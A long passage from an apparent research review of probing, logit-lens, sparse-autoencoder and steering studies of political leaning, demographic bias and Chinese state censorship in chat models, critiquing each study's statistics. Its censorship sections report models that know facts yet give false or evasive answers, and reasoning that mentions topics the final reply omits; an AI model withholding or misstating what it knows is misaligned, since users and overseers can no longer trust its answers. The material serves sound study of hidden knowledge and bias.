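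The result also depends on which names count for each side. If *GOP*, another name for the Republicans, has a probability of 0.0020 in the example, the Republican total rises from 0.0005 to 0.0025 and the log-odds fall from 2.0 to 0.4. Researchers need to fix both lists of names before seeing the results, because otherwise they could keep adding names until the result favours one side. Opening tokens that belong to neither side should count separately, as in Haller and colleagues' charts of yes-or-no answers, where tokens such as *I* have their own colour.

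None of these controls shows where a tilt comes from, so the researcher also needs to test the base model. If the base model has the same adjusted log-odds of 0.3, the tilt probably comes from the original training text; if it has no tilt, chat training may have added it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) makes this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, though with a probe for party instead of the lens. It ran 84 prompts through the base and chat versions, ranging from "Abortion access in America should be..." to "The best way to cook a steak is...", so the set includes its own neutral prompts. Unfinished sentences like these suit a base model, which may not handle a chat template well. Testing the chat model on the same sentences with and without the template would help separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

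The last control is an intervention, and the pronoun studies suggest how to design one. Following Trinley and colleagues, a researcher could write prompts in which rival explanations lead to different answers. In "I usually vote Republican. My neighbour votes Green. Which party has the better tax policy?", a model that agrees with the user would favour the Republicans, and a model that repeats the latest name would favour the Greens. If *Democratic* still gains over a matched neutral prompt, neither agreement nor repetition can explain it.

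The researcher could then remove the direction that separates the party names at layer 20 and read the complete replies, removing random directions as a control. If the replies treat the parties the same way as before, the tilt at that layer had no visible effect on them. The test should also cover earlier layers and other positions, such as the word "tax", because in Prakash and Lee's models the pronoun depended on the first five layers at the word "doctor".

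## Trained probes and interventions for party and demographic identity

The studies that come closest to testing a chat model's party leaning use linear probes instead of the logit lens. A probe can detect political information that the lens misses, but its score is harder to interpret.

### What a probe measures

To train a probe for party, a researcher collects a model's activations for texts by Republicans and Democrats. The researcher then fits a direction $w$ and a constant $c$ so that the score

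$$s = w \cdot h + c$$

is high for the Republican texts and low for the Democratic ones. This is the same kind of dot product that gives a logit. But where the lens uses the model's own unembedding row for *Yes*, a probe takes its direction from the labels. Any direction that separates the two groups will do, whether or not it points towards a word and whether or not later layers respond to it.

Suppose a model has three numbers in its residual stream. The unembedding row for *yes* is (1, 0, 0) and the row for *no* is (0, 1, 0), so neither logit depends on the third number. At some layer the state is (2, 1, 1) if the user is conservative and (2, 1, −1) if the user is progressive. Ignoring normalisation, the lens gives *yes* a logit of 2 and *no* a logit of 1 for both users, while a probe that uses the third number identifies their politics every time. If a later layer adds the third number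 to the logit of *no*, the user's politics affect the answer. The probe would be just as accurate if no later layer used the third number, but then deleting that number would not change the reply.

A probe can fit almost any labels on its training texts because activations contain thousands of numbers. Researchers therefore test it on texts held out from training. Even then, high accuracy may only mean that texts with different labels differ in some obvious way, such as topic or style.

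### Predicting how legislators vote

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict how liberal or conservative American politicians are. They used DW-NOMINATE scores as labels, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They asked three chat models from 2023 for a statement by each of 552 politicians (the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress), then trained a separate probe on each attention head.

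The best probes were mostly in the middle layers. The averaged predictions of the 32 best heads had a rank correlation with the real scores of 0.87 for Llama 2 7B, 0.864 for Mistral 7B and 0.885 for Vicuna 7B. Shuffling the scores among the politicians reduced the correlation to about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better overall, which suggests that a direction is a reasonable description of how these heads represent the information.

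Much of this correlation could come from party alone. If the two parties were equally large and their scores didn't overlap, a probe that identified each politician's party but ordered its members randomly would reach a correlation of about 0.75. A correlation of about 0.5 within each party would be enough to raise that to 0.87. The probes therefore seem to distinguish moderates from hardliners to some extent, but less precisely than the overall correlation of 0.87 suggests.

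The prompts contained little except the politician's name, so the models might have memorised the published scores. To check this, Kim and colleagues asked the models for statements by 400 news outlets and applied the same probes without retraining them. The predictions still correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' slant, so the probes had found something more general than facts about politicians.

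The probes detected the perspective the model was writing from, which need not be its own. In an essay on immigration, Mistral first gave the arguments of supporters and then those of opponents. The probe's score was liberal during the first part and conservative during the second, although the essay was balanced. Across many issues, Mistral's probe scores showed a possible conservative skew. But in a separate test, when the model had to continue "I believe that", raters judged its statements to lean liberal.

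### A party direction from congressional tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When given a single tweet and asked for its author's party, the model was right 64.4 per cent of the time.

The probes did much better. Tam measured them by AUC, the probability that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in layers 0 to 4, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and then rose slowly towards 0.945 at the last layer. At layer 18, which Tam chose for further experiments, it was 0.935 on tweets the probe was not trained on.

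The model's 64.4 is an accuracy and the probe's 93.5 is an AUC, so the 29-point difference between them doesn't measure how much knowledge the model hides. At layer 18, the average scores of the two parties' tweets are 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between them would classify about 83 per cent of tweets correctly, which would make the comparable gap about 19 points. Tam also points out that many tweets, such as a senator's yearly "Happy Festivus", have no partisan content. These tweets lower the accuracy of both the model and the probe, so they can't account for the remaining gap.

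Part of the gap probably arises because the probe was trained on many thousands of labelled tweets, while the model answered without any examples. A gap that arises this way is not evidence that the model is concealing anything. Unless each politician's tweets are all in either the training set or the test set, a probe can also learn to recognise individual politicians by their habits and use this to classify their tweets in the test set.

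Tam also tried a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations of the two parties, which reached an AUC of only 0.715. She infers that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. That may be true, but a single partisan direction in a noisy activation could also produce the gap between this AUC and the trained probe's. The difference of averages doesn't account for how much each number in the activation varies for unrelated reasons, whereas a trained probe can give the noisy numbers less weight.

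### A "Republican" score behind balanced replies

*The Neutral Mask*, also by Tam, uses this layer-18 direction to score its 84 unfinished sentences in the base and chat versions of the model. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

| Text | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic tweets, chat model | −0.086 | 0.073 |
| Republican tweets, chat model | 0.080 | 0.097 |
| 84 prompts, base model | 0.101 | 0.235 |
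| 84 prompts, chat model | 0.169 | 0.07 |

The base model's scores ran from −0.5 for "The ACLU fights for..." to 1.253 for "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", and it continued both sentences in each organisation's own voice. The chat model's scores ran only from −0.011 to 0.388, and its completions described both organisations from an outsider's perspective. Its response on abortion described the topic as complex and sensitive, then listed arguments for and against.

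The chat model's average score is about twice that of the Republican tweets. If the score measured opinion, the model would be more Republican than the typical Republican tweet, yet Tam found its replies balanced on every political prompt. Part of the problem is that the zero point lies about halfway between the two parties' tweets, and there is no reason for a neutral sentence of another kind to score zero too. As with party names under the logit lens, the useful comparison is with non-political text. The sentence about cooking a steak got nearly the same score in both models, which suggests that the offset has little to do with political content.

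To find out where the offset comes from, Tam broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is its strength. Her autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 64 have nonzero strength at a time. Because the partisan score is a dot product, it splits into the same parts. Of the 0.169, the constant contributes 0.114, the features 0.041 and the approximation error 0.013.

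A single feature accounts for most of the net contribution from features. The 20 tweets that activate it most strongly cover topics from Afghanistan to fentanyl, but they share a format, with numbered points, sources and formal language. Republicans wrote 18 of them. The probe learned whatever distinguished the two parties' tweets, including their format. A chat model also writes in numbered points and formal language, so it scores as slightly Republican for its style.

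This feature adds only about 0.03, and the larger constant is harder to explain. *The Neutral Mask* attributes it to the average position of congressional tweets on the partisan axis. But the average Democratic tweet scores −0.086 and the average Republican one 0.080, so the average of all tweets must lie between the two and can't be 0.114. The constant may still be an artefact of the autoencoder, which was trained only on tweets, and nothing in the analysis suggests that it is a policy preference.

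Tam also identified five features that respond to recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration. None was active in the chat model on any of the 84 prompts, but they were rarely active in the base model either. There, the anti-Biden feature was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and a feature for social-justice advocacy was active on six prompts, including ones about a healthy breakfast and buying a car.

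### Comparing the base and chat models

The narrower range of scores in the chat model is the main evidence that chat training compresses the partisan signal. But Tam cautions that she trained the probe on the chat model, so the base model's scores only measure how widely its activations vary along a direction that means something in the chat model. They don't show whether the base model represents a sentence as left-wing or right-wing. On a typical prompt, the models shared only 18 of the 64 active features, so the direction may well mean something else in the base model. The text of the base model's replies often matched its scores, but confirming the pattern would require a probe trained on the base model.

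The prompt format could also narrow the range. *The Neutral Mask* doesn't specify at which token Tam measured the activations or whether she used the chat template. If she used the template and measured at the last token, she measured the chat model at the same marker on every prompt, but the base model at different words. Activations at the same token would be more alike. This would also help explain why one style feature was the top contributor on 83 of the 84 prompts, and why the chat model used only 244 different features across all the prompts, while the base model used 706.

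If the chat model's scores stayed within a narrow band without the template, chat training would be the likelier cause.

### What happens when researchers push on the direction

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by steering the model or by removing the probe's direction from its activations. Steering means pushing the activations along that direction while the model writes.

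Kim and colleagues steered their three models as the models wrote statements on nine issues, and the text became more liberal or more conservative as intended. The correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two. Steering worked best on abortion and immigration. It had almost no effect when they applied it only from the middle layers to the last.

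Tam steered Llama 3.1 on 150 prompts. When she steered it left, it continued "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" with a study that found benefits for about 41 million workers. When she steered it right, it cited a study that put the cost at $1,200 a year for the average family. The model also invented statements by real politicians and experts. Its advice on where to live changed from Austin and Portland to Oklahoma City and Omaha, but its advice on which car to buy did not become partisan.

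But the paper shows selected completions instead of counting how often the push had the expected effect, and some of those completions don't match the direction of the push. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was pushed left or right. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, it warned of a "grave threat" to democracy when pushed left, but ended by arguing that a larger court would be constitutional when pushed right.

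More importantly, we should expect steering toward either side to work in any model that can write for both. Its success shows that the direction can influence the text, but not that the model favours either side without steering. Removing the direction is a better test of a leaning, because a tilt that depends on the direction should then disappear.

Tam's results from removal were mixed. The minimum-wage completion became balanced, but the Obamacare completion still opposed repeal, and another called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". She suggests the remaining slant could be spread throughout the model, lie in other dimensions her probe missed, or re-emerge in later layers. The slant could also be ordinary variation between completions. Repeating each prompt many times, with random directions removed as a control, would help separate these possibilities.

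In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam steered the base and chat models with individual features on 12 prompts. The anti-Biden feature made the base model call diversity programmes "a joke", but the chat model still described them neutrally. At its strongest, this steering changed the partisan score by 1.46, almost nine times the gap between the average Democratic tweet and the average Republican one. She concludes that chat training disconnects partisan representations from the text.

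"Severs" is too strong, because in her other paper, steering the same chat model along the full partisan direction reversed its stance. The full direction may have effects that a single feature lacks. The format may also matter, since several completions in *The Amplifying Mirror* read like web pages, with bylines and podcast descriptions. This suggests that the model was continuing a document instead of answering as an assistant. If so, chat training may have made the model neutral mainly when it answers in its usual format.

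Tam also notes that steering moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models, and takes this as evidence that the chat model's representations still respond to steering. But the score is a dot product, so adding a fixed vector changes it by a fixed amount in any model. The equal shifts would have occurred even if nothing in either model responded.

### Does forced choice create the left lean?

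Many studies report that chat models lean left, which seems to conflict with the balanced replies in *The Neutral Mask*. Tam argues that the results differ because most of those studies use forced-choice tests. A model that has to agree or disagree with more regulation can't reply that both sides have good arguments. Its answers may then correlate with liberal positions on a particular set of questions even if it has no underlying political orientation.

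Tests of written answers have shown that forced choice affects the results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that a general tendency to agree with statements can be one cause, and therefore also collects open-ended answers.

However, the left lean also appears without fixed options. The unsteered statements that Kim and colleagues collected were on the liberal side of the scale for all three models. Each statement began with "I believe that", which pushes the model to express a view, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Still, the model could have continued with "both sides have a point", and the opening words don't favour the left.

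*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews other evidence from ordinary text. People who rated replies from various models perceived a left-leaning slant on American topics. In another comparison, text from language models resembled the language of Democratic legislators more than that of Republican ones. This similarity could again reflect style, whereas the raters judged complete replies.

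The format also can't easily explain differences between models given the same test. *MillStone* (2025) cites work by Rozado in which base models were relatively unbiased and models with further training leaned left. But the base models may have looked neutral only because they answered almost at random, so this comparison isn't conclusive either. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), which also criticizes multiple-choice tests, cites evidence that models often give left-leaning responses even when the prompt is meant to bring out conservative views.

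Tam's distinction between a real bias towards liberal policies and default answers that happen to be liberal also has a problem. If those defaults were consistent over many varied questions, they would amount to a latent leaning. They might never influence a reply when the model can stay neutral, but they could matter when a user asks for a one-word answer or a ranking of policies.

Forced choice probably exaggerates the lean or brings it out, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. Tam's evidence covers one model and 84 sentences, and she judged balance by reading the replies herself. A stronger test would use many realistic requests. *IssueBench* (2025) has thousands of writing-assistance prompts per issue, and *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) uses automatic stance detection to measure the positions taken in open-ended answers. Applying either approach to models whose activations researchers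 have also probed would show how well the internal scores predict slant in ordinary use.

### More than one kind of left and right

Using a single left–right direction also means assuming that a model represents politics along one line. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a separate direction for each of four political dimensions (economic, diplomatic, civil and social) in eight open models. In Llama 3 8B, activations for free-market statements, which they count as right-wing, overlapped with those for civil-liberty statements, which they count as left-wing. This makes sense because both kinds of statement argue for less state control. A probe that learned "right-wing" mainly from economic texts might therefore score a defence of free speech as right-wing.

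Zhang (2025), *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, found that directions trained on voting scores transferred well to detecting political bias in text but less well to simulating how people vote. Zhang infers that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures. Steering also affected liberal and conservative outputs unequally, so reversing a push to the left may not produce an equal push to the right.

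Studies disagree about which layers matter most. Kim and colleagues found the best heads in the middle layers. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) found that statements by people with different political views, ethical theories or personalities differ clearly only in the last third of the layers. Both results can be right, because Cintas and colleagues looked for differences that account for much of the variation in the activations, while a probe can pick up a small but reliable difference. In Tam's model, the party of a tweet was already easy to predict at layer 14 of 32 and became only slightly easier after that. A political distinction might therefore be detectable in the middle layers and become more prominent later.

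Using the same methods, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) conclude in *Beyond the Surface* that a model may refuse because it lacks the representations for a good answer, and not only because of a safety rule. They steered two chat models towards conservative answers. Gemma 2 9B gave more of them, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused more often. They then used sparse autoencoders to count active features and found about 7.3 times as many per political statement in Gemma as in Llama. When they removed a small set of political features from Gemma, it refused more often too.

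The feature counts support this only weakly, because they come from two separately trained autoencoders, and the one for Llama was made for the base model. The removal experiment is better evidence, provided that removing unrelated features doesn't have the same effect. If Kabir and colleagues are right, a refusal to answer a political question doesn't necessarily mean that an opinion was suppressed.

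### How competent a model takes a user to be

Demographic bias in activations may be easier to interpret than political leanings when there is a clear reason a trait should not matter. For example, a user's race should not affect a model's estimate of how much she knows about her own profession. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested this with the chat models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

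The researchers first found a direction for expertise by comparing activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for beginners' statements. Then they asked the models 2,000 questions from 20 professions and added a remark about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman". They recorded the user's score on the expertise direction and the reading level of the reply. When they steered the models towards expertise, the reading level rose, so the direction affects how the models write.

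The scores differed by age and education, which should matter. Adults scored higher than children, and in two of the three models, college graduates scored higher than people without a degree. But the scores also differed by race, gender and income. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, gave white and black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. The differences don't follow one familiar stereotype, since Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and black users.

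Race and gender made little difference to the reading level of the replies, but income affected it in all the models. The researchers therefore describe the race and gender effects as latent and the socioeconomic effect as visible in behaviour too. One figure caption reports no significant differences for race and gender, which is hard to reconcile with the text unless it refers only to the reading levels. Stating the user's profession generally reduced the differences.

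"Latent" here means that an effect doesn't show up in the reading level of the replies. Replies could use equally long words for everyone and still explain more basics to some users or encourage others less, and other measures of behaviour may detect those differences.

A second experiment used a decision with a clear outcome. The models judged 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that suggested different races and genders. Fuentes and Mueller found no significant difference in hiring rates between the groups, although the internal expertise scores did differ. Steering along the expertise direction changed the rates considerably:

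| Model | Steered away from expertise | Not steered | Steered towards expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

So steering along the expertise direction can affect hiring, and demographic traits affect candidates' scores along it. This doesn't show that the traits affect hiring, because steering strong enough to halve the hiring rate was probably much stronger than the natural differences between groups, and differences that small may not change any decision. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so its decisions evidently depended on other things. Llama also accepted 95 per cent of all candidates, which limits how large a gap between groups could be. A test with more borderline candidates would be more likely to reveal one.

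### Information that a model has but barely uses

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse. Information about a group is readable if a probe can recover it, faithful if groups with similar opinions in real life are also close together in the activations, and used if the model draws on it when it answers.

Robbani tested whether groups with similar survey answers also have similar activations in Mistral 7B, a base model. The American survey data covered 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For every pair of groups of the same type, the study compared the distance between their survey answers with the distance between their activations. After correcting for the search across more than a thousand locations in the model, the rank correlation reached 0.63 for the best types, which were groups defined by age and party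 and groups defined by education and income. It was only 0.21 to 0.32 for groups defined by race and religion. One attention head in layer 11 had a significant correlation for all six types of group, and Qwen3-8B-Base has a similar head.

The answers reflected little of this. When Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt with that of another group, the predicted answers moved closer to the new group's real answers by about 0.004, against a total error of about 0.37. In a chat version of Mistral, the shift was 3.9 per cent of the error. This suggests that the models hardly used the identity to answer more accurately. The paper says the predictions hardly moved, but the measure counts only movement towards the correct answers, so a model that changed its answers a lot in the wrong way would also score close to zero.

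A probe on that one attention head came 21 to 31 per cent closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. This is not good evidence that the model contains information about groups that its answers leave out, because a simple baseline did better than the probes. For groups defined by age and party, the average error was 0.300 for the model's answers and 0.211 for the best probe, but only 0.133 when the prediction was the average answer of all the other groups to the same question, which uses no information about the group's identity. The probes also recovered almost nothing about which groups agreed more with a particular question, and the model's own answers did at least as well at this.

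So the probe's advantage came mostly from better estimates of how people in general answer each question. Studies of party or gender need the same comparison to check whether a probe that predicts a group's views better than the model's replies do also beats a guess that ignores the group.

Robbani then transplanted identity information between prompts to see whether it changed the answers. The effect was clearest ($p = 0.002$) for race combined with political ideology, one of the identity types with the least faithful internal arrangement. Neither of the two most faithful types had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. How faithfully the model arranged the groups therefore did not indicate whether it used that information in its answers.

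These interventions covered only 12 pairs of groups per type, so they could easily miss a real but modest effect. They also changed one layer at a time, and a model that stores the same information in several layers could recover it from the others. Robbani has so far run them only on the base version of Mistral, so it is still unknown whether chat models make more use of what they represent about a group.

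## Political censorship as a test of suppressed answers

Robbani's models hardly used the information they represented about groups, though nobody had trained them to withhold it. Some Chinese chat models, by contrast, omit information because their developers want them to. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, as Liu, Yu and colleagues explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). Researchers can therefore study withheld answers in these models without first training them to keep a secret.

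### Known facts and recognisable refusals

Answers about censored events can be checked against known facts, unlike answers to most political questions. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues assembled 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They used an uncensored model to collect more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention, and a second model to check them.

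Two Qwen3 models from Alibaba often gave false answers to these questions, but sometimes gave correct ones. When the researchers showed the models their own replies and presented them as another model's work, they recognised falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. Recognising a falsehood is easier than recalling the truth, so the occasional correct answers are better evidence that the models know the facts. The error rates don't represent questions about Chinese politics in general, because the researchers had picked the questions that Qwen answered worst out of 960.

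The trained response is often easy to recognise too. In an example from *R1dacted* (2025), a small version of DeepSeek-R1 replies, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) measures how likely DeepSeek-R1 is to refuse by comparing the logits of *Sorry* and *Okay* in the final output. A logit lens could follow the same two tokens through the layers.

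Finally, researchers can put the same questions to models from other developers, or ask one model about similar events elsewhere. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, paired questions about Tiananmen with questions about Kent State, where American troops shot student protesters in 1970. Of 38 models with usable results, four censored the questions about China over 20 percentage points more often than the matched ones. Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE had the largest gap, at 74 points. However, one of the four was Amazon's Nova, and several Chinese models showed almost no gap. The Chinese model Kimi K2 had a gap of 88 points in an earlier round with only eight questions, but this fell to 9 points with 32 questions.

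### Why detecting the topic proves little

To find out whether models recognise sensitive topics, Frank trained linear probes on nine open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, OpenBMB and Microsoft. The training set had 24 prompts on sensitive subjects, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and 24 matched prompts on other subjects. The probes separated the two sets perfectly in every model, at every layer tested.

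In Qwen3-8B, however, probes also perfectly separated food from technology, science from history, and geography from music. Frank then assigned the labels "sensitive" and "neutral" at random, and the probes still scored 100 per cent from layer 3 onwards.

A straight line can separate three points on a sheet of paper however they are labelled, unless the points lie on one line. In $d$ dimensions, the same is true of $d + 1$ points. Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a probe can fit any labelling of 48 prompts. A perfect score on the training prompts is therefore not evidence of a censorship mechanism. Frank points out that the same score would equally support the claim that the model has a dedicated food detector.

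A harder test is to train the probe on five sensitive subjects and test it on the sixth. Random labels then gave about 50 per cent, while the real labels gave between 93.8 and 100 per cent in the eight models tested. Frank chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results, though, and over a range of layers fixed in advance GLM-4 scored only 79 per cent and Phi-4 83. The test sets were also tiny. (The paper's list of prompts per subject adds up to 24 instead of 48, and its scores only make sense if every subject had twice as many as listed. Even then, two of the six subjects had just four prompts each.)

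The probes may not have detected political sensitivity, either. The sensitive prompts all concern China or its government. If most of the matched prompts don't, a probe that only detected the topic of China would also pass the test. Testing the probes on harmless questions about China, such as its cooking or geography, would help rule this out.

The probes scored 99 per cent on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, so that model also represented whatever they detected. A model can evidently recognise these subjects without having learned a Chinese developer's rules for answering them.

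### From detection to response

Frank calls the step from recognising a topic to choosing a kind of response "routing". The best evidence that routing is a separate step comes from the models' replies. Human reviewers classified four models' replies to the same sensitive questions in Chinese. All four models had scored above 93 per cent on the held-out subjects. A reply could belong to more than one category.

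| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

The percentages are based on 32 replies per model. These seem to come from 16 questions, each answered once normally and once as a control with an unrelated change to the activations. Small differences therefore mean little, but the contrast between Qwen and GLM is far too large for the small sample to matter.

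The language of the question can also change the response. GLM-Z1, another model from Zhipu, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese, including ones about Tiananmen. Since it gave the facts in English, it probably didn't refuse for lack of information.

Frank also cites Yi-1.5-9B, whose activations distinguish sensitive topics although it almost never refuses to discuss them. This is a weaker example than it looks, because a model can censor without refusing. In Frank's own tests of the Qwen family, Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 questions in Chinese and the two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none, but an automated judge gave the newer models the highest possible score for pro-government slant. The judge tends to label replies evasive when people don't (45 per cent of replies in another task, against 16 per cent for a human rater), so the exact scores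 are doubtful. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that also process images. Tracking *Sorry* will therefore work less and less well in lens studies, because a slanted answer can begin with any word.

Frank also argues that each laboratory's models organise this step differently, partly because the direction for political sensitivity in Qwen3-8B has almost no similarity to the one in GLM-4-9B (a cosine of 0.004, where 1 means identical). This comparison is very weak evidence, because two separately trained models have no common coordinate system, so their directions would probably look unrelated even if both models worked in the same way.

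In a follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looks for the components that turn recognition into refusal. Frank finds that in Qwen3-8B the process seems to start at an attention head in a middle layer, just after the model has recognised the topic, and that heads in later layers strengthen the signal. The first head's measured effect was only about 1 per cent of the total difference, so it can't control the refusal alone. Direct logit attribution, which measures only direct effects on the output, largely missed this starting point, ranking the head 292nd out of 1,152 heads. The lens similarly missed the early effect of users' opinions in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

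### True and false completions

Another way to look for withheld facts is to compare the probabilities of true and false statements. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) does this for 31 facts at up to four levels of intensity, from neutral to provocative. Sanchez counts eight sensitive topics, but the paper's table lists nine, including Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan.

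For each fact, the model sees a short heading $c$, such as "Tiananmen Square events". Sanchez then calculates how probable the model finds a true statement $t$ and several false ones $f_i$ as continuations. The margin compares the log-probability of the true statement with that of the most probable false one:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_j \ln P(t_j \mid c, t_{<j}) - \max_i \sum_j \ln P(f_{ij} \mid c, f_{i,<j})$$

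A positive margin means the model gives the true statement a higher probability than any of the false alternatives. For the neutral Tiananmen item, the true statement is that the government deployed military forces against civilian protesters. One false alternative describes a patriotic celebration that ended peacefully. The margin is 17.96, so the model gives the true statement about 63 million times the probability of the most likely false alternative.

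| Intensity | Facts | True statement preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 | 8 |
| Pointed | 9 | 2 |
| Accusatory | 8 | 3 |
| Provocative | 5 | 1 |

Sanchez concludes that the model has the knowledge but suppresses it as the framing becomes more intense. But the fact being tested also changes between levels. The provocative Tiananmen item, which has a margin of −17.56, is about the censorship of later discussion, not the events of 1989. A model could know that the army was deployed without knowing how Chinese schools or social media treat the subject today. To isolate the effect of framing, all four levels would have to express the same fact.

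Wording also affects the margin directly, because every token adds a negative number to the sum. If each token has a probability of 20 per cent, a statement of 15 tokens scores −24.1 and one of 18 tokens scores −29.0. Three extra words could lower a true statement's score by almost 5 points, and a rare word such as "sinicization" could lower it by several more. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens would reduce the effect of length, but not that of rare words.

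The pass rates above the neutral level are also close to chance. In the published examples, each true statement is compared with three false ones, so a model choosing at random would favour the true one about a quarter of the time. The model favoured it for 6 of the 22 non-neutral items, or 27 per cent. It seems more likely that the model doesn't distinguish the statements than that it consistently favours the official version.

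Sanchez measures all of these margins at the final output and does not read any intermediate layer, so the results can't show the kind of late suppression that *Semantic Gravity Wells* showed for banned words. The margins also come from Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no training as an assistant. If it prefers a false statement, it may have learned to do so from its training text. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that this text includes state-controlled media, which can shift a model's answers. Running the same statements through the chat version would show what assistant training adds. Researchers could then use a lens to check whether the true statement leads at a middle layer.

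### Words that appear only in the reasoning

A reasoning model's written reasoning can be compared with its final reply without access to its activations. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. They checked whether the topic's words appeared in the model's reasoning and in its reply. If the reasoning contains four of these words and the reply contains one, the reply scores 25 out of 100.

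Only 12 topics led to an error message or an empty response. For another 72, or 11 per cent, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the reply contained none of its words. This happened most often with topics involving the legal system, politics or historical events. It never happened with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

The comparison set has only 20 topics. If 11 per cent of all replies lacked the topic words regardless of politics, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of finding no such case among the 20. Reasoning also tends to start by restating the question, so it will contain the topic words more often than a reply that uses synonyms. But scores were lower on the sensitive topics overall, and the researchers' examples include replies unrelated to the question, which synonyms can't explain.

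They also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a related model, and treated V3's text as the reply R1 should have written. Words such as *transparency* and *government* were often missing from R1's actual replies, but *comment*, *dimension* and *objective* were missing even more often. V3 received only the reasoning, without the question, so it may have reviewed the reasoning as a piece of writing, in which case some of the "missing" words never belonged in a reply.

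The audit compares earlier text with later text, so it can't show what happens between layers. It also used DeepSeek's online service, where a separate filter may block or replace replies. The error messages probably came from such a filter, which a lens applied to the downloaded model would not detect.

### Withheld knowledge is not a preference

GLM-Z1's answers in English and Qwen3's occasional correct answers are good evidence that a model can know a fact and leave it out of a reply. They don't show that a model is withholding an opinion when it gives a neutral reply about the minimum wage, because people can know the same facts about a government and still disagree about whether to support it. If a lens showed *massacre* at layer 20 before a model refused to discuss Tiananmen, this would suggest that the model had learned what happened there, but it would not reveal the model's opinion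 of the Chinese government, if it has one.

Refusals are also a poor guide to a model's preferences. Liu and colleagues gave ten models requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. A second experiment varied which side a request supported and whether it involved organising people. Organising affected refusals more than the side did, and the models often refused to help even with peaceful mobilisation in favour of the government, which would be surprising if they were refusing out of loyalty to it.

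This fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors tolerate much criticism but suppress anything that could bring people together to act. The political side of a request may still matter, since the Chinese models also refused some criticism that involved no organising. The study cannot show that regulation caused the pattern, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and design.

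The same design would work for opinions on domestic policy. A researcher could ask a chat model for a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage and another against it. If the model declines both equally often, it is probably following a rule about the topic, and the refusals don't show which side it favours. If it declines one more often, its behaviour is slanted, but the cause could be a one-sided rule rather than a political leaning.
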